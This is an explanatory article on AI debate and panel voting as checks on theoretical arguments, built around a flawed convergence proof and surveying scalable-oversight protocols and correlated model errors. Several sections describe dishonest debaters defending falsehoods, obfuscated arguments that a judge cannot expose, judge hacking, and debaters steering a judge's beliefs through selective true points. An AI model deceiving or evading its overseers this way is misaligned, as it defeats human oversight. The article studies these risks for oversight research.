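# Multi-model AI debate as a check on theoretical arguments, and the risk of shared bias

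## What AI debate is and what it is asked to check

AI debate is any procedure in which two or more AI models argue over a claim, and then a person, another model or a vote decides whether the claim holds. The models are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have proposed debate both to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do and to get better answers from existing models. Either use can involve a theoretical argument, meaning a chain of reasoning for a claim that no quick experiment can settle. Examples include proofs, derivations in physics and philosophical arguments.

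### A proof with a hole in it

A sequence starts at √2, and each later term is √(2 + the previous term). Someone claims that the sequence converges (its terms settle ever closer to one fixed number) and that this number is 2. Their proof follows.

1. The first term is √2, and each next term is √(2 + the previous term).
2. Every term is positive.
3. The terms approach a limit L. The next term approaches L as well, so L = √(2 + L).
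4. Squaring both sides gives L² − L − 2 = 0, so L is either 2 or −1.
5. Positive terms cannot approach −1, so the sequence converges to 2.

The conclusion is true. The first few terms are about 1.414, 1.848, 1.962 and 1.990. But the argument doesn't prove it, because step 3 assumes that the sequence converges, which is half of the claim. The same gap leads to a false result for a sequence that starts at 3, where each later term is 2 less than the square of the one before. The terms are again positive, and a limit would again have to satisfy L² − L − 2 = 0, so the same five steps "prove" that this sequence also converges to 2. In fact, its terms are 3, 7, 47, 2207 and so on upwards. Once somebody notices the gap, the original proof is easy to repair by showing that the terms of the original sequence keep rising and never pass 2.

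*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this error circular reasoning, where a proof assumes its own conclusion, or a restatement of it, openly or implicitly. It is one of the paper's ten types of failure in AI-written proofs, and the paper's opening example is a circular proof by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A single error of this kind can invalidate every later step. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set for step-by-step checking of mathematics, requires human annotators to mark a step wrong if it depends at all on an earlier wrong step, even if its own computation is correct. By that rule, steps 4 and 5 are also wrong because they depend on step 3, although their algebra is correct.

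The slip is also easy to miss. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 AI-written proofs at university level, then compared the grades with those of seven AI judges. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed about 75%. Those judges are now at least a generation old, so the percentages have probably changed. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that their own AI grader often treated a fatal gap as a bit of missing justification and gave partial credit to a proof whose whole method had failed. A grader that makes this mistake would take a point off the five-step proof for not spelling out the limit and otherwise accept it.

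Another difficulty is the lack of an answer key. A sum can be checked by comparing its final number with the correct one. In the example, that comparison would mislead, because the flawed proof also reaches the correct answer, 2. Many proof problems have no final answer to compare, as Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, which leaves expert reading. Expert reading is slow (the *QEDBENCH* grading took over a thousand hours) and not perfectly consistent. When Ospanov and colleagues had two annotators mark the same 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7, the marks matched exactly in 58% of cases and came within one point in 85%. Those annotators had a marking scheme, which a philosophical argument lacks. A mathematician can also rewrite an argument in a formal language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step, but this is usually not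 possible for a philosophical argument.

### Four ways to put models on the case

Suppose several models face the question "Do these five steps prove the claim?"

In a panel vote, several models, say five, answer separately and the most common answer wins. If two of them spot the missing convergence and three do not, the panel returns "yes, it proves it" by three to two, and nobody weighs the two dissenters' objection. A related method, self-consistency, polls one model many times. Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model writes out different reasoning paths, and the answer that most of them reach wins. Voting suits questions with a short final answer better than it suits proofs, because two "no" votes may rest on objections to different steps, one of which is sound.

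Peer debate starts the same way, but each model then reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for more than one round. When one model objects that nothing before step 3 shows that a limit exists, the other four see the objection and may accept it. They may also persuade the objector to drop it, since models, like people, sometimes adopt an answer because their peers hold it. The models decide the outcome among themselves, and *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate formats on legal questions, distinguishes two ways of doing so. They can negotiate until enough of them agree, or stop debating and vote, for instance by each ranking the candidate answers.

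In judged debate, one model argues that the proof holds, another argues that it fails, and a separate judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and typically has less expertise than the debaters. Suppose the opponent objects that step 3 assumes convergence, and the defender replies that taking a limit is standard practice. The opponent then asks which earlier line shows that the limit exists, and offers the sequence 3, 7, 47 as a case in which the same five steps go wrong. The judge now needs very little calculus, because it is enough to reread two short lines and check that 7 squared minus 2 is 47.

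In the last set-up, a single critic model lists alleged faults in another model's answer, and a person or a judging model assesses them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker judge sees a proposed answer together with a critic's stance or argument. This critic is closer to a verifier than to an advocate, and it doesn't have to attack a good proof. But no one replies to the critic. A critic might correctly object that squaring in step 4 can introduce false solutions (it introduces −1), and the judge would have to work out alone that this is harmless because step 5 removes −1.

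Experiments on judged debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced the version that later work mostly follows. The judge can question the consultant for as long as seems useful, but a coin flip decides whether the consultant must argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A consultant told to defend the five-step proof would answer every question about the algebra truthfully, and the judge might never ask about the limit. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as this judge, though no ordinary chatbot is instructed to defend falsehoods half the time. Michael and colleagues meant the coin flip as a worst case. Developers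 commonly train models on human ratings, and where the raters can't tell true from false, that training rewards answers for sounding true.

### Two origins

Judged debate goes back to *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who were then at OpenAI. They were working on what is now called scalable oversight, which means methods by which a weaker supervisor can check the work of a more capable system. They observed that people can show a machine how to do some tasks, and that there are others they can't do themselves but can judge by the result. In harder tasks, even a finished answer may hide a flaw too subtle for a person to find. A system could be trained to point out flaws too, but an alleged flaw can itself be mistaken, and so can the reply to it. Letting each side keep answering the other leads to a debate.

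In their version, two agents receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The purpose is to train the agents, which improve by playing against each other, much as programs learned to play Go. Once they are good, the developer can skip the debate and just take the answer. Using live debates to check an argument, as in the example above, is a later and looser application of the idea.

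Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A false answer has to fit with everything else the judge can check, so the opponent needs to find only one place where it doesn't. Their example is a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. Alice and Bob keep narrowing the dispute until it rests on one inference simple enough for the judge to check without knowing what most of the words mean. Because Alice committed to the location of the *first* mistake, she can't switch to another complaint when that one fails.

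Theorems from complexity theory support idealised versions of the game, but Irving and colleagues treated the central claim as empirical. They expected the page about the long proof to leave readers uneasy, and some of that unease remains. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. The requirements include human judgments that reward correct answers reliably enough and a way to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can locate efficiently.

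Peer debate began separately, with Du and colleagues' *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which had the more practical aim of getting better answers from existing chatbots. Several instances of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. There was no outside judge, no instance was assigned a side, and no training took place. The hope is that different models catch different mistakes. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) credits Du and colleagues with finding that debate helps most when the first answers are diverse and wrong in different ways. Most of Du and colleagues' experiments, however, used copies of a single model, though one small test paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard. They acknowledged that the copies sometimes converged confidently on a wrong answer.

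Both procedures are called debate, but results about one do not carry over to the other. Higher scores on school mathematics from peer debate are not evidence that a weak judge can catch a strong model defending a falsehood, and a theorem about perfect play before a judge does not apply to five chatbots working towards a consensus. The deepest difference is that peer debate assumes the models argue for what they actually believe, while debate before a judge does not. After a talk by the researcher Samuel Bowman, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), someone in the audience asked why AI debate doesn't look more like scientific peer review, where people argue for what they believe. Bowman replied that one shouldn't assume this of language models, and that a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect, is a closer comparison.

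### When every model misses the same step

Both hopes depend on at least one participant seeing the flaw. Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, so they may well overlook the same things, such as the flaw in step 3. In worked solutions, "Let L be the limit" normally follows a proof that the limit exists, and a model trained on many such solutions could easily accept the line here without that proof. Five such models would vote unanimously that the proof is valid, just as they would for a proof that really was. In a peer debate, none of them would raise an objection for the others to consider. In a judged debate, the opponent has to attack something, so it attacks the squaring in step 4. The defender answers correctly, and the judge decides that the defender has the better argument and certifies a broken proof.

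The original design does little to prevent this. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of matched strength, since a much stronger debater could lie without being caught, and they suggested giving both the same network weights. Debaters with the same weights also share blind spots. Training might still gradually reduce some of these, but only if a debater happens to find a flaw they both usually miss, wins the round, and learns from it.

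Researchers can measure how far models' errors coincide (their error correlation), and the proof-grading studies contain a few early hints. Ospanov and colleagues describe a case in which repeated samples from a grader all contained the same error, so a majority vote could not remove it. Ma and colleagues studied a grader that runs on OpenAI's o3. It misjudged 28.9% of the proofs written by o3, against 23.3% and 16.9% of those from the other two sources. They suspect some bias towards proofs from the grader's own model, though o3's proofs may just have been harder to grade. Gonzalez and colleagues looked for favouritism within model families, allowing for the quality of the proofs, and found almost none. This is mildly reassuring about favouritism but less so about shared blind spots, because a comparison between families would miss an error that judges from every family overlook.

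The judge can also be a source of error. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. The five-step proof could trigger this bias because its conclusion is true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term judge hacking for a debater learning to win by exploiting such tendencies. Bowman raised the possibility that some blind spots in human judges will survive any amount of practice and correction. Using debaters from different companies would not help with those. For example, a judge who half remembers calculus may find "let L be the limit" so familiar that the correct objection sounds like a quibble, whichever model makes it.

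## What has been proved about debate before a judge

Irving and colleagues supported judged debate with a theorem in 2018, and theorists have since been replacing its assumptions with more realistic ones. In these papers, Alice defends an answer, Bob attacks it, and the judge is a simple procedure that answers small questions correctly. Each theorem identifies questions on which the honest side can win. An "honest" debater here is one that follows the prescribed strategy and gives correct answers, so a sincere model that has made a mistake does not count as honest.

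### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which theorists use as a rough stand-in for "feasible". The class P contains the problems that such a procedure can solve, and NP those for which it can check a proposed solution. A judge can handle P alone, and NP with one AI that proposes solutions. With an opponent, the question becomes whether Alice has an opening statement that survives every possible reply from Bob. Each further exchange adds another layer of this kind. If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. Perfect play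 in Go with a limit on turns is an example. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. They illustrate the method by counting the primes in a huge range. The judge can't do the count itself, but it can test whether a single number is prime.

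In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must also say how many are in the lower half, and she correctly says four. This commits her to three between 9 and 16. Bob says that this half is wrong. Alice splits it, giving one prime from 9 to 12 and therefore two from 13 to 16, and Bob picks the upper part again. She gives one for 13 and 14, which leaves one for 15 and 16, so she claims that 15 is prime. The judge checks that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a hundred rounds are enough for all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

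This works because a false total must have at least one false part, and the same is true each time a false part is split. The judge only has to subtract and test one number. Bob, however, has to know at every round which half is wrong, and for a large range that means counting the primes himself. The theorem allows this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who never errs. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies, and they pointed out that the method has a gap when a process involves chance. Alice could choose a series of random events that are each plausible but together produce a very improbable outcome, and repeated halving would not expose a false step.

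### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems under rules of this kind. Dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, which both sides knew were wrong even though neither could find the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. Bob knows that one of these statements is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could repeat the process and factor the number, which is believed to be infeasible. So he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked, and the debate almost always ends on a small range that contains no factor. Alice therefore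 usually wins, even though the same halving exposed her in the prime-counting game.

An honest argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. In both cases, the chain of reasoning is long, every step that anyone checks is fine, and the opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere. Siding with the chain lets obfuscated arguments win, but siding with the opponent makes long correct arguments lose.

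Barnes and Christiano did not expect the factoring example to be a problem, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics debates worried them more, because they could see no difference in form between the honest and dishonest arguments. They also described a strategy for defending an answer, in which the debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything. The honest side also had difficulties, since two honest arguments that they laid out as trees had about 30 nodes each with less than half the tree expanded. At the ends of the branches,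 the largest difference between the two sides' probabilities was about 100% against 96%, so a judge often needed 99% confidence to pick the right one.

When debaters have limited computing power, the problems that debate can decide shrink from PSPACE to roughly those the debaters could verify themselves (the class MA, a randomised relative of NP). Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument deserves trust only if searching it at random would turn up a flaw if it had one. Such an argument must be short, or robust enough to hold unless many of its steps are wrong. They also doubted that many important decisions could rest on such arguments. An expert often has good reason to be 90% confident but cannot write down an argument that a layperson could check line by line, because the reasons involve concepts and experience that the layperson lacks.

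### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by dropping the halving. Alice writes her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob no longer has to guess which half contains the flaw, and he does about as much work as Alice. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of questions the human judge must answer stays constant however long the argument is.

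The protocol relies on cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano had introduced to stop debaters from changing what they meant mid-debate. A debater can question a separate copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. This is easy with a language model, which can be run again without the earlier messages. A dishonest debater then has to stay consistent across copies without knowing which part of its argument is being challenged.

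Human answers also vary from person to person, so the paper includes a version of the protocol for a judge whose answers are partly random. In its example, Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out one study. She predicts that three quarters of raters would see a clear methodological flaw in it. If Bob objects, the question goes to raters, and Alice wins if the share who see such a flaw is close enough to three quarters. This version works only if small shifts in the raters' answers don't change the conclusion much. If K is the largest factor by which such a shift can be magnified in the final result, the number of human answers needed grows with K², and the protocol saves effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. With K equal to 1, the formula printed in the paper gives about 20 million answers for the one disputed step, though the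 version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants.

A judge who doesn't waver can decide a debate after reading very little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. Suppose Alice writes down every intermediate value of a calculation and Bob names one value that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes about 20 bits if Alice wrote a million values, and then three bits of Alice's: the disputed value and its two inputs. For every problem that efficient debate can decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input. When an answer depends on every bit of the input, no protocol can do much better, because a judge who reads 10 bits one after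 another can be led to only about a thousand different places.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge has to read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Their bound depends on the size of the calculation that checks the debate, so if that check took a trillion operations, the judge would have to read about 43 bits, which is still very few. But the result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that Bob finds the faulty value.

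*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the reasoning that satisfies an AI may be short, while the version a person could judge step by step is too long even for the AI to write out. Debaters would then have to use the short version to choose which parts of the long one to explore, and the problem of obfuscated arguments would return.

### Probabilities in place of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the breakdown into sub-claims but gave Bob an easier job. He estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn. The judge rules on the last sub-claim. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, provided she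 gets their direction right.

Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice can pick one and say that his estimate is too low, and she will usually be right, but he is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by about 0.01. Obfuscation gains her almost nothing, because she can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable.

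Bob could abuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on every part of a good argument. The protocol therefore favours Alice only when her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρₛ × ε of being wrong, whatever the pattern of errors. The number ρₛ measures how fragile the argument is (ρ without the subscript stands for error correlation). An honest Alice with a stable argument made of sub-claims she can answer is guaranteed a positive score on average, because a lying Bob must eventually contradict either himself or the judge, and the points at stake grow each round. A dishonest Alice cannot gain, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol also rejects correct arguments that are not stable.

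The protection against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions. It also takes the form of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response, so his winning strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways. His extra work grows by a factor of eight with each added sub-claim, so it is modest only if the breakdown has few of them. With ten sub-claims, these factors alone multiply to more than a billion.

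The paper's own theoretical argument had a hidden fault in the earlier preprint. The main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used probabilities conditional on other sub-claims. The corrected version uses the overall probability of each sub-claim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as co-authors, found the error and repaired it in the revision of July 2026.

### Penalising fragile arguments

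The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can either show that Alice's breakdown is too fragile or pick a sub-claim to pursue.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. A rule agreed in advance, such as "the claim holds if most of these do", must lead from her answers to her claim, or she loses.
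3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with odds taken from his calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to that one, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. After a fixed number of levels, the judge decides the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer to it.

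Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone accepts that it is justified if most papers in the field are correct and support it. She says that two thirds of the papers are correct and support it. If her claim is false, the true share is at most half, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, which is 1/4, so a handful of samples will probably reveal an error.

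Now suppose Alice says 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. One bad paper among the 50 is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure there isn't one. The rules instead let him win by pointing out how fragile the argument is, even if all 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong.

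The measure of fragility, ρₛ, is called fractional block sensitivity. A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims would reverse the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1, and ρₛ is the smallest possible total weight. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her, it takes 17 reversals to remove the majority. Each of the 66 then needs a weight of 1/17, so ρₛ is 66/17, or about 3.9. (The exact two-thirds calculation gives 4.) If she says that 50 of 99 support her, each of the 50 is critical by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρₛ is 50.

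Bob also uses these weights to choose a sub-claim. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong must form a critical set, since correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρₛ. If Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, he has at least a 1/ρₛ chance of picking a wrong one. Alice is then defending a falsehood one level down, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the chance that she is defending a falsehood in front of the judge is at least 1/ρₛᵈ. Obfuscation doesn't help Alice, because Bob can choose this way without knowing where the flaw is.

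With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, a full check would cover 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρₛ is 4 throughout, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false answer. Just under 300 repetitions raise that chance to at least 99%. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. With six levels, a single debate's chance of catching a false answer is at least 1 in 4,096, while a full check would cover more than 900 billion claims.

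Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning it is the best policy for each side whatever the other does, and this holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would.

They also proved that nobody can do substantially better under the same assumptions. Any checker must ask the judge on the order of ρₛᵈ questions, even if it can see the whole tree of sub-claims and has an honest Bob to help. The proof assumes that the checker and Bob can learn the judge's views only by asking. For ordinary computer programs, theorists know far more powerful verification methods that use the program's code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read a person's judgment in this way.

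### Proofs as chains of steps

A proof is valid only if every step is valid. In the terms of the last protocol, AND joins the steps, each step is critical by itself, and ρₛ equals the number of steps. In the five-step proof about the sequence of square roots, a check of one random step has a 1 in 5 chance of landing on step 3, the faulty one.

Grouping the steps doesn't help. A thousand-line proof might have ten parts, each with ten lemmas of ten lines. Then ρₛ is 10 at each of three levels, and 10³ is 1,000, the same as reading every line. If Alice keeps splitting the proof in half, ρₛ drops to 2, but it takes ten levels to reach single lines, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Barnes had already raised the point in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which presented the earlier version of that protocol. She read its stability condition as excluding any proof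 that needs all its steps to be correct.

For fully formal mathematics, the PCP theorem makes it possible to re-encode a proof so that an error shows up almost everywhere. Reading three randomly chosen bits then gives a real chance of noticing it. The theorem no longer holds once the steps depend on a black box such as human judgment, as noted in the paper on doubly-efficient debate. Anyone with a fully formal proof can also check it in Lean without re-encoding it.

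Philosophical and conceptual arguments can be less fragile, depending on how they are built. If Alice offers one argument that needs all three of its premises, ρₛ is 3. If she offers three separate arguments and says that each is sufficient, ρₛ is 1, because if the conclusion is false, whichever argument Bob picks contains a flaw. This is much better, as long as the judge can recognise the flaws. But separate arguments for a philosophical thesis often share a premise or an intuition, and a judge who wrongly accepts it may accept all three. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author doesn't work on debate, raises a related problem for the prover-estimator protocol. The method for making an argument stable takes a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, but asking the judge questions cannot establish that they are independent.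 Brown-Cohen and Irving themselves wondered whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent.

For most proofs that people want checked, the more useful model is one in which the argument is written out in full. Language models can read a thousand lines, so Bob can read them all and bring one to the judge. The check then works only if Bob notices the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed in 2023 that debaters can predict very accurately how a person would answer any question, and they conceded that this may overestimate the debaters. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the honesty of one of the two debaters as a strong assumption. If both models share a misconception about limits and miss the flaw in step 3, neither is honest in the technical sense, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

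Using a different model for Bob to avoid shared errors fits poorly with the theory's assumptions. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes debaters with the same knowledge and similar computing power, such as two copies of one model. A very different or stronger Alice could steer the debate in ways that Bob couldn't counter. Different models may therefore be able to hide flaws from each other, although two copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws.

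The sensitivity protocol is less exposed to this, an advantage that seems underrated. Bob picks at random, so the protection against false answers doesn't depend on him noticing anything. A misconception he shares with Alice doesn't weaken that protection as long as the judge doesn't share it too. With twenty random checks, the probability that step 3 reaches the judge is almost 99%, although the judge could just as easily read all five steps of such a short proof.

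### When the judge is wrong

All these theorems model the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer, and they define the correct result as whatever follows from the oracle's answers. If the judge accepts "let L be the limit" wherever it appears, then step 3 is correct under this definition, and a perfect debate will certify the five-step proof. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their judges were "limited but free of error". In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the case of a judge who is wrong about some of the questions as an open problem. How often people misjudge debates has to be measured by experiment.

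Even occasional errors by the judge make lies harder to detect. If the judge in the 4³ = 64 example wrongly rejects one in a hundred of the true claims at the bottom, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least once in 300 repetitions, so a single loss no longer shows that she lied. Counting losses instead takes many more repetitions, because a liar may lose only about 2.5% of the time, compared with 1% for an honest Alice. If the errors are random, the judge can check each claim several times, or several judges can vote, but neither method helps when every judge makes the same mistake every time.

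Another reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post raised the case of people who always find claims with a negative tone improbable. Irving answered that debate speeds up a very large evaluation that people could in principle carry out in full, so if the full evaluation would go wrong because people are biased, the debate can go wrong too. He hoped that some protocols could be made robust to some kinds of systematic error. He was particularly concerned about using such methods to judge AI safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

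The theorems also assume that the breakdown is sound, and for theoretical arguments this may be the harder condition to meet. Alice could present the square-root proof as two sub-claims: any limit of the sequence must be 2 or −1, and all the terms are positive. Bob would find no fault by sampling these sub-claims, because both are true. The mistake is that they don't imply the conclusion. They are also true of the sequence 3, 7, 47, …, which has no limit. Li and colleagues require the agreed rule to reject a breakdown like this, and they assume that people can easily verify that it does. That is reasonable for "most of the papers support it", but in philosophy people often disagree about whether the premises are enough for the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano's 2020 rules let a debater challenge the breakdown instead of a sub-claim, but a judge who can't see the missing premise would have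 trouble deciding that challenge too.

### What else the judge comes to believe

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when all the assumptions hold and the verdict is correct, the winning debater can still choose which true things to say. In their example, a debater correctly proves that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also comes to believe that maintenance was neglected, which nobody debated. A debater attacking the five-step proof has little opportunity to do this, but one attacking a philosophical argument could choose, from several sound objections, the ones that make a whole school of thought look careless.

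Holland and colleagues studied this in the version of doubly-efficient debate for judges whose answers vary. Alice has to report a probability at each step, and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies, so she can shift each report slightly up or down depending on what she wants to convey. Small enough shifts leave her chance of winning almost unchanged, but the information they carry accumulates over the rounds. With K equal to 1, the permitted shift is less than 1/2,400, and the information grows with the square of the shift, so it would take on the order of millions of rounds to convey much. The bridge example doesn't depend on such small margins and is probably the more serious worry for debates in ordinary language.

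A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge the average of Alice's reports over a window of recent rounds, which reveals a steady drift that no single report would show. In the analysis, Alice wins at most 1 time in 150 if she shifts her reports enough for the window to detect, but still wins at least 3 times in 5 if she reports without bias and is defending a true claim. A longer window gives the judge more to check. The remedy would not catch a debater who reports every probability accurately and only chooses which true points to make.

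## How much agreement between models should count

A panel vote is simpler than any of these protocols because it only counts how many models approve the argument. It has no honest debater to rely on and no small question for a judge to settle. The count's strength as evidence depends less on the number of models than on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for counting votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem for a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. It has two conditions.

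- **Competence:** every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is above 1/2.
- **Independence:** learning that one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

If each model on a panel correctly judges 80% of sound arguments and 80% of flawed ones, a majority is right 90% of the time with three models, 94% with five and 98% with nine. By the same theorem, adding models makes the majority less accurate when each model is right less than half the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority on a panel of five would be right 32% of the time.

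These are averages over all votes, and a particular vote can be stronger or weaker evidence. Suppose an argument is as likely to be sound as flawed before the vote, and each model approves a sound argument with probability 0.8 and a flawed one with probability 0.2. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 4, and each rejection divides them by 4. A vote of three to two in favor leaves odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, the same as approval from a single model. Five approvals give odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

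That last figure depends heavily on the votes being independent, and models that never see each other's answers can still go wrong for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to treat votes as statistically independent just because no voter influences another. Shared evidence, concepts and methods make voters more likely to be right or wrong together. For language models, the common causes include their overlapping training text and the wording of the argument they have all read.

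### Effective voters

Error correlation can be measured by scoring each model 1 for every argument it misjudges and 0 for every argument it gets right. The error correlation ρ is the correlation between two models' scores, averaged over all pairs of models. For two models that are each wrong on 20% of arguments, ρ is 0 if both are wrong on the same 4%, which is what chance would produce. It is 0.5 if both are wrong on the same 12%, and 1 if both are wrong on the same 20%, because they then share every mistake.

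The share of models that err varies from argument to argument, and correlation makes it vary more. The effective number of voters is the size of an independent panel whose share would vary by the same amount. For k models it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

| ρ | 5 models | 20 models | Limit for any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
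| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As models are added, a panel's effective number of votes quickly approaches a limit of 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.5, fifteen extra models add about a quarter of a vote. Values in this range are realistic. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average ρ of about 0.39 for nine language models, which makes them worth about 2.2 voters. Letting the models talk before they vote tends to raise ρ further.

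Political scientists and economists studied correlated votes long before language models existed. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) summarises two results by Krishna Ladha. In 1992, Ladha showed that a majority still outperforms the average voter under certain conditions on the voters' average competence and overall dependence. If one group tends to be right when another is wrong (negative dependence), a majority can be more accurate than it would be with independent voters. In 1993, he modelled the dependence as a hidden factor that affects every voter alike. The majority usually still outperformed a single voter, but by less as the correlation rose.

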